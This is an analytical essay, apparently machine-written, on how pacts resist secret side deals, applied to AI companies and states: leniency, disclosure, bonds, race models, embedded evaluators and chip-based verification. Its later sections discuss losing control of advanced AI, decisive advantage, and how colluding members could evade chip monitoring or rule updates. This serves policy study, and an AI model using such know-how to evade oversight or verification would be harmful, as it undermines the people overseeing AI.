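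Records kept while a pact is running are more useful than records of its failure. The Sugar Institute's notes cover ordinary weeks as well as scandals, and include both correct and mistaken suspicions. But they omit any discount that no other refiner suspected.

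## Rules that make side deals hard to keep

A side deal needs every partner's consent, as Bella and Carol's did, so the members of a pact can block it by giving just one partner a reason to refuse. Secret payments weaken this defence, since a partner who gains can compensate one who would lose. Members can respond by making the payments public, or by keeping the partners' combined gain too small for any payment to make the deal worthwhile for all of them.

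### Disclosing payments and contracts

Ali and Liu describe a firm that buys 10 units of a good every period from two suppliers. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm and costs the suppliers nothing. Suppose δ is two thirds, the firm keeps $4 of the $10 total, and each supplier gets $3. The firm and the first supplier could cut out the second and share its $3.

If everyone can see who pays whom, the response to a side deal can depend on how the firm and the first supplier split the money. If the firm keeps $4 or more, the suppliers compete from then on and earn nothing. The first supplier then refuses the deal, because it would get at most $6 once, while staying in the agreement is worth $9 in present value. If the firm keeps less than $4, everyone ignores the breach, and the firm refuses because it would lose money.

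If the payment is secret, nobody else knows which partner to punish. The firm can give the first supplier the whole $10, which is more than $9, and recover its loss later when the suppliers compete.

Members of a pact could require one another to list all contracts and transfers among themselves and with any non-member that could help break the pact. If they also treat an unlisted payment as a breach in itself, nobody has to prove what the money was for.

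Partners can still pay in ways that no list covers, as the sugar refiners did when they overpaid customers for storage. When the breach itself is hidden, a list of payments may provide a clue, but only if someone checks the list for one.

### Rewarding the first to report

The partners in a hidden breach already know about it, so members can try offering one of them a reward for revealing it. Competition authorities use leniency programmes to do this with cartels. Under the American programme, revised in 1993, a cartel member can avoid government penalties by being the first to cooperate fully and provide evidence. Borrell, Jiménez and Ordóñez-de-Haro (2019) report that up to 53 jurisdictions have such programmes.

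Suppose developers A and B secretly race together, and each gains 2 a month compared with keeping the pact. Every month there is a 10% chance that C finds out. The deal then ends, and A and B each lose 12 in present value. With δ at 0.95, a partner that continues can expect gains of about 13.8 and penalties of about 8.3. If the first to report gets an amnesty and a reward R, it reports when

R + 8.3 > 13.8.

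Amnesty alone isn't enough, but a reward above 5.5 is. The reward needed depends heavily on the chance of discovery. It is about 1 if that chance is 15%, but more than 40 if C could never find out on its own. A reward therefore works better alongside inspections than in place of them.

A could pay B to keep quiet, but A can report too. If the reward for reporting is 8, each needs at least 8 to stay silent. Together they need at least 16, but the deal is worth only about 11 to the two of them.

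The reward should also be smaller than the penalty on the other partner. With a penalty of 12 and a reward of 15, A and B could stage a breach, have A report it and share the profit of 3.

### Leniency in the laboratory

A partner may report for less if it fears that the other will report first. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) tested this with 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. Participants played in pairs as competing firms that could form a cartel by discussing prices. Each firm earned 100 per period under competition and 180 if both charged the best cartel price. A firm that undercut this price earned 296 and left its partner with 20. After each period, a pair had an 85% chance of staying together for another.

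In one version, cartels were legal. In the other three, an authority detected a cartel with 10% probability each period and fined both firms 200. Either firm could also report the cartel, and could do so secretly before it learned the other's price. With fines only, a firm that reported still paid its own fine. With leniency, a firm that reported alone paid nothing, and with rewards it also received the 200 its partner was fined. If both reported under leniency or rewards, each paid half the fine.

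Even the reward was slightly too small to make a firm betray a partner if the two trusted each other completely. Continuing the cartel was worth 400 more than competing, if the firms re-formed it whenever the authority broke it up. Undercutting and reporting earned a firm 196 in extra profit plus the 200 reward, for a total of 396. But a firm whose partner betrayed it lost 280. With the reward, a firm therefore did better to betray its partner if it thought the chance that its partner would betray it in the current period was more than about 2%. With leniency alone, the threshold was about 45%.

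| | Cartels legal | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of periods with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per period that a member reports a cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The competitive price was 3 and the best cartel price was 9. When reporting earned a reward, members reported 118 of 120 cartels in the first period. Most members seem to have formed cartels as a trap for the other firm. No pair took turns reporting, although this would have cancelled out their fines over time.

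Leniency greatly reduced the number of cartels but left average prices about the same as with no law, because the surviving cartels charged more. Bigoni and colleagues warn that the average cartel price of 7.0 is somewhat inflated, since prices in price wars after a report no longer counted as cartel prices. They think members became more careful about cheating because cheating and reporting together usually led to a long price war.

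Fines without leniency also raised cartel prices, in this case because firms could discipline each other by reporting. When one firm undercut the other, the victim reported the cartel 29% of the time, even though it had to pay a fine itself. In a version without reporting, cartel prices in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Partners in a side deal could use a pact's reporting system in the same way, with A threatening to expose B if B went back to restraint. Amnesty weakens that threat because B can report first.

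### Leniency outside the laboratory

Researchers have to infer the real-world effect of leniency from the cartels that authorities catch. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) did this with 20 years of American cases and found results consistent with better detection and deterrence. The European evidence is weaker. Brenner found no sign that the EU's 1996 programme made collusion harder, although his data didn't cover an important revision in 2002.

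*Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012) explains how leniency for cartel members who confess could even increase the number of cartels. An authority that spends time on confessions has less left for other investigations. Cartels then face a lower risk of discovery, so their members also have less reason to confess. In the model, the number of cartels rises if penalties are low and a case with a confession takes as much work as one without. Harrington and Chang quote a 2007 assessment that the European Commission had about 60 staff to deal with 50 cartels.

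In the developers' example, if handling reports reduced the chance of discovery from 10% to 5% a month, the side deal's value to each partner would rise from 5.5 to about 14.4. A reward of 8 would then no longer persuade anyone to report.

Harrington and Chang find that leniency tends to break up unstable cartels, whose members worry about who will confess first. Members of stable cartels worry more about ordinary investigations, so these cartels may last longer if leniency weakens those investigations. The number of confessions is a poor measure of a leniency programme's success, because a programme can deter cartels without receiving any confessions, or receive many while cartels become more common.

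Firms may also use leniency for their own ends. *Strategic leniency* (2020) lists punishing a member that cheated, leaving a cartel that is no longer useful, and falsely reporting rivals in the hope of getting them fined. It adds that outsiders can rarely verify such motives. FREE Policy Briefs' *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences* says it is unclear whether leniency has prevented repeat offences or whether firms have learned to collude under it.

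Cartel members can also escape the threat that leniency creates by merging, because two partners that become one company no longer have to fear each other's confession. Marx and Zhou (2018) studied 28 years of European Commission decisions and found that leniency appears to speed up mergers between cartel members. A pact that rewards informants might therefore also need a rule on mergers.

### Paying employees to report

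A company that expects to earn 100 million from a side deal won't report it for a reward of 10 million, but one of its engineers might, because employees rarely share much of the gain. A joint project also involves many employees. If 40 people know about a side deal and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is about 55%.

In July 2025, the US Department of Justice began offering rewards to individuals who report cartels. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Offers New Incentives For Reporting Antitrust Violations*, they can receive 15% to 30% of a criminal fine of at least $1 million, unless they led or started the scheme. The department made its first award in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026). It gave $1 million to an informant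 who had reported rigged bids on an online auction platform for used cars. The platform's owner agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine.

Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook* argues that corporate leniency had been producing fewer results, and that companies now have to report before their own staff do, as well as before their rivals. It quotes an official who saw "a frenzy of people coming forward", but he was promoting the programme, and one award is too few to judge it by. Mondaq's *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment* reports that the same official has suggested companies seeking leniency may soon have to testify before a grand jury and at trial. This would make their evidence more useful but confessing more burdensome.

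These programmes rely on courts to collect the fines. Members of a pact without an outside enforcer can offer amnesty themselves, but they have to find the money for rewards. They should also pay informants outside the pact quickly, because in Miller and Watson's model their promises to non-members don't outlast the next renegotiation. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026) introduces an anti-fraud programme that it calls the first to pay an up-front award for tips leading to criminal charges.

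Finally, members should pay for evidence they can check. If they act on an accusation alone, they invite the kind of extortion that Barron and Guo describe.

### Extending concessions to everyone

A most-favoured-party clause entitles each party to any better terms that another party receives. In the earlier example, chip maker D planned to sell 3,000 chips to A for 18 and the same number to B for 18. D then had a reason to sell B 4,500 for 20.25 instead, which would have cut the value of A's chips to 13.5.

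Suppose A's contract guarantees it the lowest price per chip. D has charged A 6 per thousand and now charges B 4.5 per thousand, so it owes A a total refund of 4.5, which exactly covers A's loss. D ends up with 33.75 instead of 36, so it does better to keep to the limit.

The wording of the clause matters, because A wouldn't use a clause that only let it demand the same contract as B. With 4,500 chips each, A would pay 20.25 for chips worth 13.5. McAfee and Schwartz doubted, for much the same reason, that such clauses could stop a supplier from making secret deals.

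D could also get around the better clause by charging B 6 per thousand and secretly returning part of it, for example as a consulting fee. The clause gives A a motive to look for such payments, but A still has to find them. The clause also doesn't prevent offers that treat everyone alike, such as the bribes in Dal Bó's scheme.

### Participation thresholds and trade measures

Members can also change what outsiders gain from staying outside. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country could gain 1.5 by staying out of a treaty. Suppose members refuse to trade with non-members, and each member's trade is worth 0.35 to an outsider. With five members, an outsider would lose 1.75 in trade, which is more than the 1.5 it gains by staying out, so it would join. With only three members, it would lose 1.05 and stay out.

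Trade measures therefore work better with a participation threshold. If the treaty takes effect only once six of the ten countries have signed, no member gains by leaving, and every outsider gains by joining until all ten are members. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer used both rules. It required at least eleven ratifications from countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. It is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed, because companies also developed substitutes.

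When most potential partners are in the pact, fewer non-members are left to make side deals with, and members don't need to know who might make one. But once members have stopped all trade with D, they can no longer threaten to do so. To deter D from a particular side deal, they have to keep trading with it until they discover a breach.

Suppose D would gain 10 from a side deal with A, and members have a 20% chance of discovering it. Threatening to stop trading with D deters the deal only if that trade is worth more than 50 to D. If A also gains 6 and can pay D, the trade must be worth more than 80, because A can cover part of D's expected loss. Members also lose by stopping trade, so they are tempted to forgive D, as with any other punishment. And if D can sell elsewhere, the threat may not deter it.

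### Bonds held by a third party

A bond is money that a member deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the pact. In the example of A and B racing together, each gains 2 a month and faces a 10% chance of losing 12. A bond slightly above 8 would raise the possible loss to just over 20, making the expected loss from the side deal larger than the gain.

A large enough bond can work even if nobody knows how much a party would gain from a breach. A party's reluctance to post one may suggest that it is considering a breach, although some companies can't spare the cash.

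Members have to decide who gets the money after a breach. If it goes to a charity, they would all prefer to cancel the penalty and give the money back. If it goes to C, C will insist on the penalty but also has a reason to accuse A and B falsely. Part of the money could go to whichever partner reports first. But if that partner received all of it, A and B could take turns reporting and lose nothing.

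The third party must be able to hold the money out of the members' reach and judge whether a breach occurred. This brings back a limited form of outside enforcement. None of the experiments described earlier tested such a bond.

Partners in a side deal could also have a third party hold A's payment to B. But they would have to tell the third party about the breach, which is riskier if informants are rewarded.

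### When transparency helps the wrong agreement

Disclosure makes all kinds of agreements easier to sustain, including harmful ones. Ali and Liu also model a labour market, in which making wages public can help firms hold pay down together, though under other conditions it helps workers raise it. A most-favoured-party clause can have a similar effect, because a seller who must extend every discount to all its customers has less reason to offer one. Companies that agree to limit a dangerous technology could use the same disclosures to fix prices.

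This is a good reason to be careful about what members disclose and to whom, but not to give up disclosure. Members could send their contracts to an inspector, who would publish only payments connected with a breach and share the rest with competition authorities. The companies would then see less of one another's prices, but they would have to trust the inspector to notice when, say, A sold software to B unusually cheaply. Leaving ordinary sales out of the records would give members an obvious place to hide side payments, so it seems better to give the inspector wide access and limit what rivals see.

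The table matches each rule to the kind of secrecy it addresses.

| Rule | What the partners hide | When the rule works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of payments and contracts | Who paid whom | Others see the breach and can punish one partner | Partners exchange favours that no contract records |
| Leniency and rewards | The breach and who took part | The reward exceeds the net value of continuing but not the partner's penalty | Partners merge, stage breaches or make false reports |
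| Most-favoured-party clauses | A concession to one party | Each party can claim the lowest price per unit | The seller returns money through another contract |
| Participation thresholds and trade measures | Which non-member might help | Members account for much of the outsiders' trade | Outsiders trade elsewhere, or members forgive them |
| Bonds | How much a party would gain from a breach | The expected loss exceeds the largest likely gain | The third party can't verify the breach, or members cancel the penalty |

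## Pacts among AI-developing states and firms

The three developers in the earlier examples agreed not to train very large models. The agreements that AI companies and governments had actually made by December 2026 are much less restrictive. They cover monitoring, audits and talks, and leave the parties free to build models of any size.

### What companies and governments have promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee read the audits and see that managers fix any problems. Baker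 Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by the end of January 2027.

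Two signatories could secretly train a model together and still keep all these promises. The Accord may matter more for the auditors it brings in, since a stricter pact could use them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic started in October with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes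 these agreements but thinks they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, but the two pledges don't form a contract. If one company withdrew its evaluators, the other would have no claim against it and could respond only by withdrawing its own.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which commit them to exchanging views on risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the text even defines an "incident", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. In November,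 the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a draft treaty under which states would limit the computing power used to train AI and monitor advanced chips.

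| Agreement | Who has promised something | Who remains free | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Other developers, including all Chinese ones | That a company has an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor finds |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Other developers | What the evaluators publish, after redactions |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Companies and all other states | What each government chooses to tell the other |
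| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody yet | Everyone | Chips and large training runs, if states adopted it |

Companies can also restrain themselves without an agreement. Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

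This conditional promise is easier to believe than the old one because Anthropic never has to keep it while a rival overtakes. But it lapses when the race is close, which is when the other companies would most like to rely on it. It also depends on Anthropic's estimate of its own lead, so a rival might get Anthropic to pause by hiding its progress, or keep it from pausing by exaggerating that progress.

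### Two firms and one disaster

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which stands for things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove this risk until safety has caught up. As long as no disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

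e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. A firm gains from its own progress at rate α and loses from its rival's at the smaller rate β.

In the simplest case, any lead over safety brings the same disaster rate λ. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this difference, the extra growth is worth the risk, and permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium.

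Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of safety until the rival catches up, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, but it avoids the disaster risk in the meantime. When λ is higher than (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile even against such a rival, so constant racing isn't an equilibrium.

For example, suppose we measure time in years and g is 0.5, α is 0.4 and β is 0.2. The two cutoffs are then 10% and 20% a year. If the disaster rate is below 10%, the firms race. If it is above 20%, they can sustain pacing, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. In that range, both firms would rather pace, but each would race if it expected the other to. When the risk grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an average they call the effective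 hazard, and the cutoffs stay the same.

A leader may lose very little by slowing down for a rival that never slows down itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. But even a small loss is enough to make a self-interested firm race.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it. If safety is too far behind, the leader won't wait, because it would give up too much growth and remain exposed to disaster while it waited.

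Faster safety progress, greater risk and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress helps because firms then give up less speed by pacing. But when the risk rises in proportion to the distance from safety, both firms still race in some cases, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. A firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

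### Progress that rivals can't see

The results so far assume that each firm can always see how capable the other is. AI companies often develop models well before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay, L, before a new capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk.

A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can race too once it finds out, but can't undo the lead. The table uses the earlier numbers and assumes firms discount future profits at 25% a year.

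| Disaster rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay. At a disaster rate of 12%, cutting the delay from two years to one would make pacing possible. At 9%, more openness would not help, because the firms would rather race even if they could see everything. With any delay, racing by both firms is an equilibrium whatever the disaster rate, so they may still race if each expects the other to.

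In this version of the model, a capability creates no risk until the firm deploys it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using an AI system internally, long before release. If so, a firm that races in secret puts itself in danger sooner than the model assumes, which should make racing less attractive. But it may also benefit sooner, for example by using the hidden system to speed up its own research.

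### Two states and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. The paper has not been peer reviewed. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win, but its precautions make it slower than if it raced. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system.

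A safe victory is worth 1. The other state then gets 1 − W, where W measures how much winning matters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, both states lose C. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses. Roussel and colleagues set B to 1.5 in their main example.

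The two conditions produce four situations. The table shows the range of C for each when the winner takes everything. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
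| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | – | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A value of 1.6 means that losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction would probably choose a much higher value. If winning mattered less, say W were 0.7, evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause once C reached about 0.8.

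The key factor is how bad the two governments think losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. But most of the government actions they list date from 2023 and 2024. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

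The two papers seem to disagree about openness. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps firms hold back. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be stable in more cases when states are unsure who is ahead, and they cite an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. The results probably differ because of how often the players choose. Seeing that a rival is close can only tempt players to cut corners if they choose just once, but players who choose repeatedly can also respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from doing so.

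### The missing third player

A further two-player model comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Two states have a pact that is worth 1 to each. If one secretly breaks it, the other races too as soon as it finds out. Winning this race is worth V, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. With a probability of catastrophe d, and a probability p that the state that broke the pact first wins, neither state breaks it if

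V × (1 − d) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for V and 10% for d. With these values, the pact holds as long as the first member to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning.

None of these models can show whether a pact is subcoalition-proof, because each has only two players, so a pair has no third player to conspire against. The only groups are each player alone and both together, and if both abandon the pact because they prefer something else, neither is a victim. A two-player pact that deters each player from breaching it alone is therefore subcoalition-proof.

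In the models with two players, racing isn't coalition-proof when racing and pacing are both equilibria and both players prefer pacing, for the same reason that mutual war wasn't in the war and peace game. This is a good argument for talks between the United States and China, if each acts as a single player, but it doesn't carry over to the six signatories of the Accord, who could form 15 different pairs.

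Roussel and colleagues leave games with more players to future work, but expect a moratorium to be stable in fewer cases. They base this expectation on Armstrong's model, which allows any number of teams to race. Each team in that model acts alone, so the model doesn't cover pairs that work together.

Aarne and Petrie's condition gives a rough idea of how acting as a pair could change states' incentives to break a pact. Suppose a pact has three states, and one that broke it alone would win 60% of the time. Its expected payoff would be 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, which is less than the payoff of 1 from keeping the pact, so it keeps the pact. If two states broke it together and won 90% of the time, each would prefer the breach if victory were worth more to it than 1/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.23.

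If the two partners have to divide a victory worth 1.5, each gets 0.75 and they keep the pact. If both can enjoy the victory almost in full, as with security from the third state, each might value it at 1.4 and they would break the pact. So a pact that no member would break alone can still fail, but only if two partners can both enjoy what they win without having to divide it.

### Three kinds of side deal

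In the first kind of secret deal, two members pool their work. AI companies can pay each other in ordinary ways, such as discounted computing time, licences or shares. If the payments stay secret, Ali and Liu's theorem implies that the two must together get at least what they could secure by acting as one company. Trust is harder to arrange than payment, because either partner could copy the finished model and exclude the other, as in the three-developer game. The other members can respond by racing, but by then the partners may have a lead that punishment can't undo.

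The second kind of side deal is between a member and a non-member that supplies or hosts its computers. On November 16, 2026, the US government tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is based in the United States. China had never agreed to do without the chips, so its companies weren't breaking a pact, but a pact on AI would face the same problem of companies using data centres abroad.

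A host can charge for a side deal through its ordinary rent, and the promise of more rent next month gives it a reason to keep quiet. If members control the supply of chips, they have more power over a host than over each other. But using that power to retaliate against a host may also damage the members' relations with one another. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rules, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar who wants the United States to address the "negative factors" it has introduced.

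The chip supplier could join the pact. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but none of its four layers of control limits whom Nvidia may supply.

In the third kind of side deal, a company works secretly with its own government. The two already have dealings that outsiders can't see. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting that August where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies talked with the government about regulating such models. These arrangements may be proper, but a secret deal to break a pact could look much the same from outside.

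A government can reward a company with contracts, permits or lighter regulation, and it would be very hard to show that any of these was a side payment. It can also punish a company that breaks a side deal. The company has less protection if the government breaks its word, although both expect to deal with each other for many years. Other companies have little power to retaliate against a government. Another state can retaliate, but it might not be able to tell whether the company acted alone.

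The same government might instead help enforce a pact among American companies, unless it wants the pact broken. According to Baker Botts, the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and its chairman says he will strictly enforce existing laws.

| Side deal | Can the partners pay each other? | Can they trust each other? | Can the others retaliate? |
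|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Easily, through ordinary contracts | Only if neither can seize the result | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| A member and a host or supplier | Easily, through rent or prices | Fairly well while the business continues | Yes, if they control something it needs |
| A company and its government | Easily, and in ways that are hard to trace | Fairly well, though the government is stronger | Hardly at all, unless they are states |

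### What verification would reveal

Aarne and Petrie mainly discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology in which a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would record what the chip did. The chip's owner could then prove to others that they had followed agreed rules. The processor could also block forbidden uses. An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, advanced chips and data centres.

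Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Other checks would supplement these tests, and national intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres.

Such a system would reveal a lot about large training runs on registered chips, but less about older chips without the processor and about small amounts of computing. Aarne and Petrie expect that small amounts wouldn't matter much at first, because the most powerful models need so many chips. But as methods improve, developers may be able to build something dangerous with computing power below the agreed limit.

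Computing records also wouldn't show who paid whom. Two members could exchange ideas, staff or money without running any forbidden job, and prepare to race as soon as the pact ended. To detect such deals, members would need separate rules on disclosure and rewards for informants.

A side deal could undermine the system itself. Aarne and Petrie say that if two rival blocs each built parts that checked the other's, other countries could trust the result only if the blocs didn't collude. They see a similar risk in updates to the rules. If three powers had to approve the chips' continued operation by majority, any two could refuse until the third gave them what they wanted. If one approval were enough, a single power might secretly keep its own chips on older, looser rules.

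Members can also choose whether to have chips enforce the rules or only to verify compliance. If members only verify, they soon learn of a breach, but they all still have the computing power to start racing at once. If the chips block forbidden uses, a breach is harder, but a member that finds a way around the block gains a bigger lead because its rivals are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this risk could make states less willing to accept such chips.

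Nobody has yet built a version that rival states would trust. Aarne and Petrie believe a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but they warn that existing commercial security chips probably have important weaknesses.

Embedded evaluators are already at work and can learn some things that chips can't record, such as a company's plans and its staff's opinions. METR works at Anthropic and also assesses OpenAI, so in principle it could notice if the two were working on the same secret project. It is less clear whether METR could tell a third company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. A rival would want this information to judge whether Anthropic was racing. METR might be able to publish a conclusion without the figures behind it, as auditors often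 do.

The evaluators' independence is another weak point. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators examine and publish. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, runs a joint business group with the company. An evaluator that earns money from a member could lose that income by exposing the member's side deals.

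### Shared danger and decisive advantage

Some researchers expect the danger of advanced AI to discourage members from breaching a pact. A disaster would harm the partners in a side deal along with everyone else, so they can't keep the gains and leave the risk to others. Under Aarne and Petrie's condition, even certainty of winning doesn't justify a breach if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/V. They give this threshold as 1/V, which doesn't follow from the condition. When V is 1.5, the threshold is one third, compared with the 10% probability they suggest. At probabilities below the threshold, the danger still helps hold the pact together, but members also need to detect breaches quickly.

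Even a very high risk may not deter a partnership that expects to be far ahead because, as Aarne and Petrie concede, such a leader could use part of its lead to slow down and make its system safer. Two companies that pooled their safety teams as well as their chips might persuade themselves that they were the responsible ones and that breaking the pact was the safest choice.

The opposite view is that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. The others could then no longer punish a breach, so no threat based on future play would deter one. If V is 2 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%, breaking the pact first is worthwhile with only a 56% chance of winning. Roussel's co-author Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have separately questioned whether winning the race would bring that advantage.

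But a decisive advantage would also make the partners in a side deal a danger to each other. Whoever controlled the finished system could dominate its partner along with everyone else, and would no longer need the partner's help. Two rival companies or states would have good reason to fear this and stay in the pact. Side deals remain plausible when the partners don't have to trust each other as equals, for example because one buys the other or is the other's government.

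AI companies would find it difficult to break a pact secretly. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. A company that broke a pact would need some of these employees to do the work and keep quiet about it.
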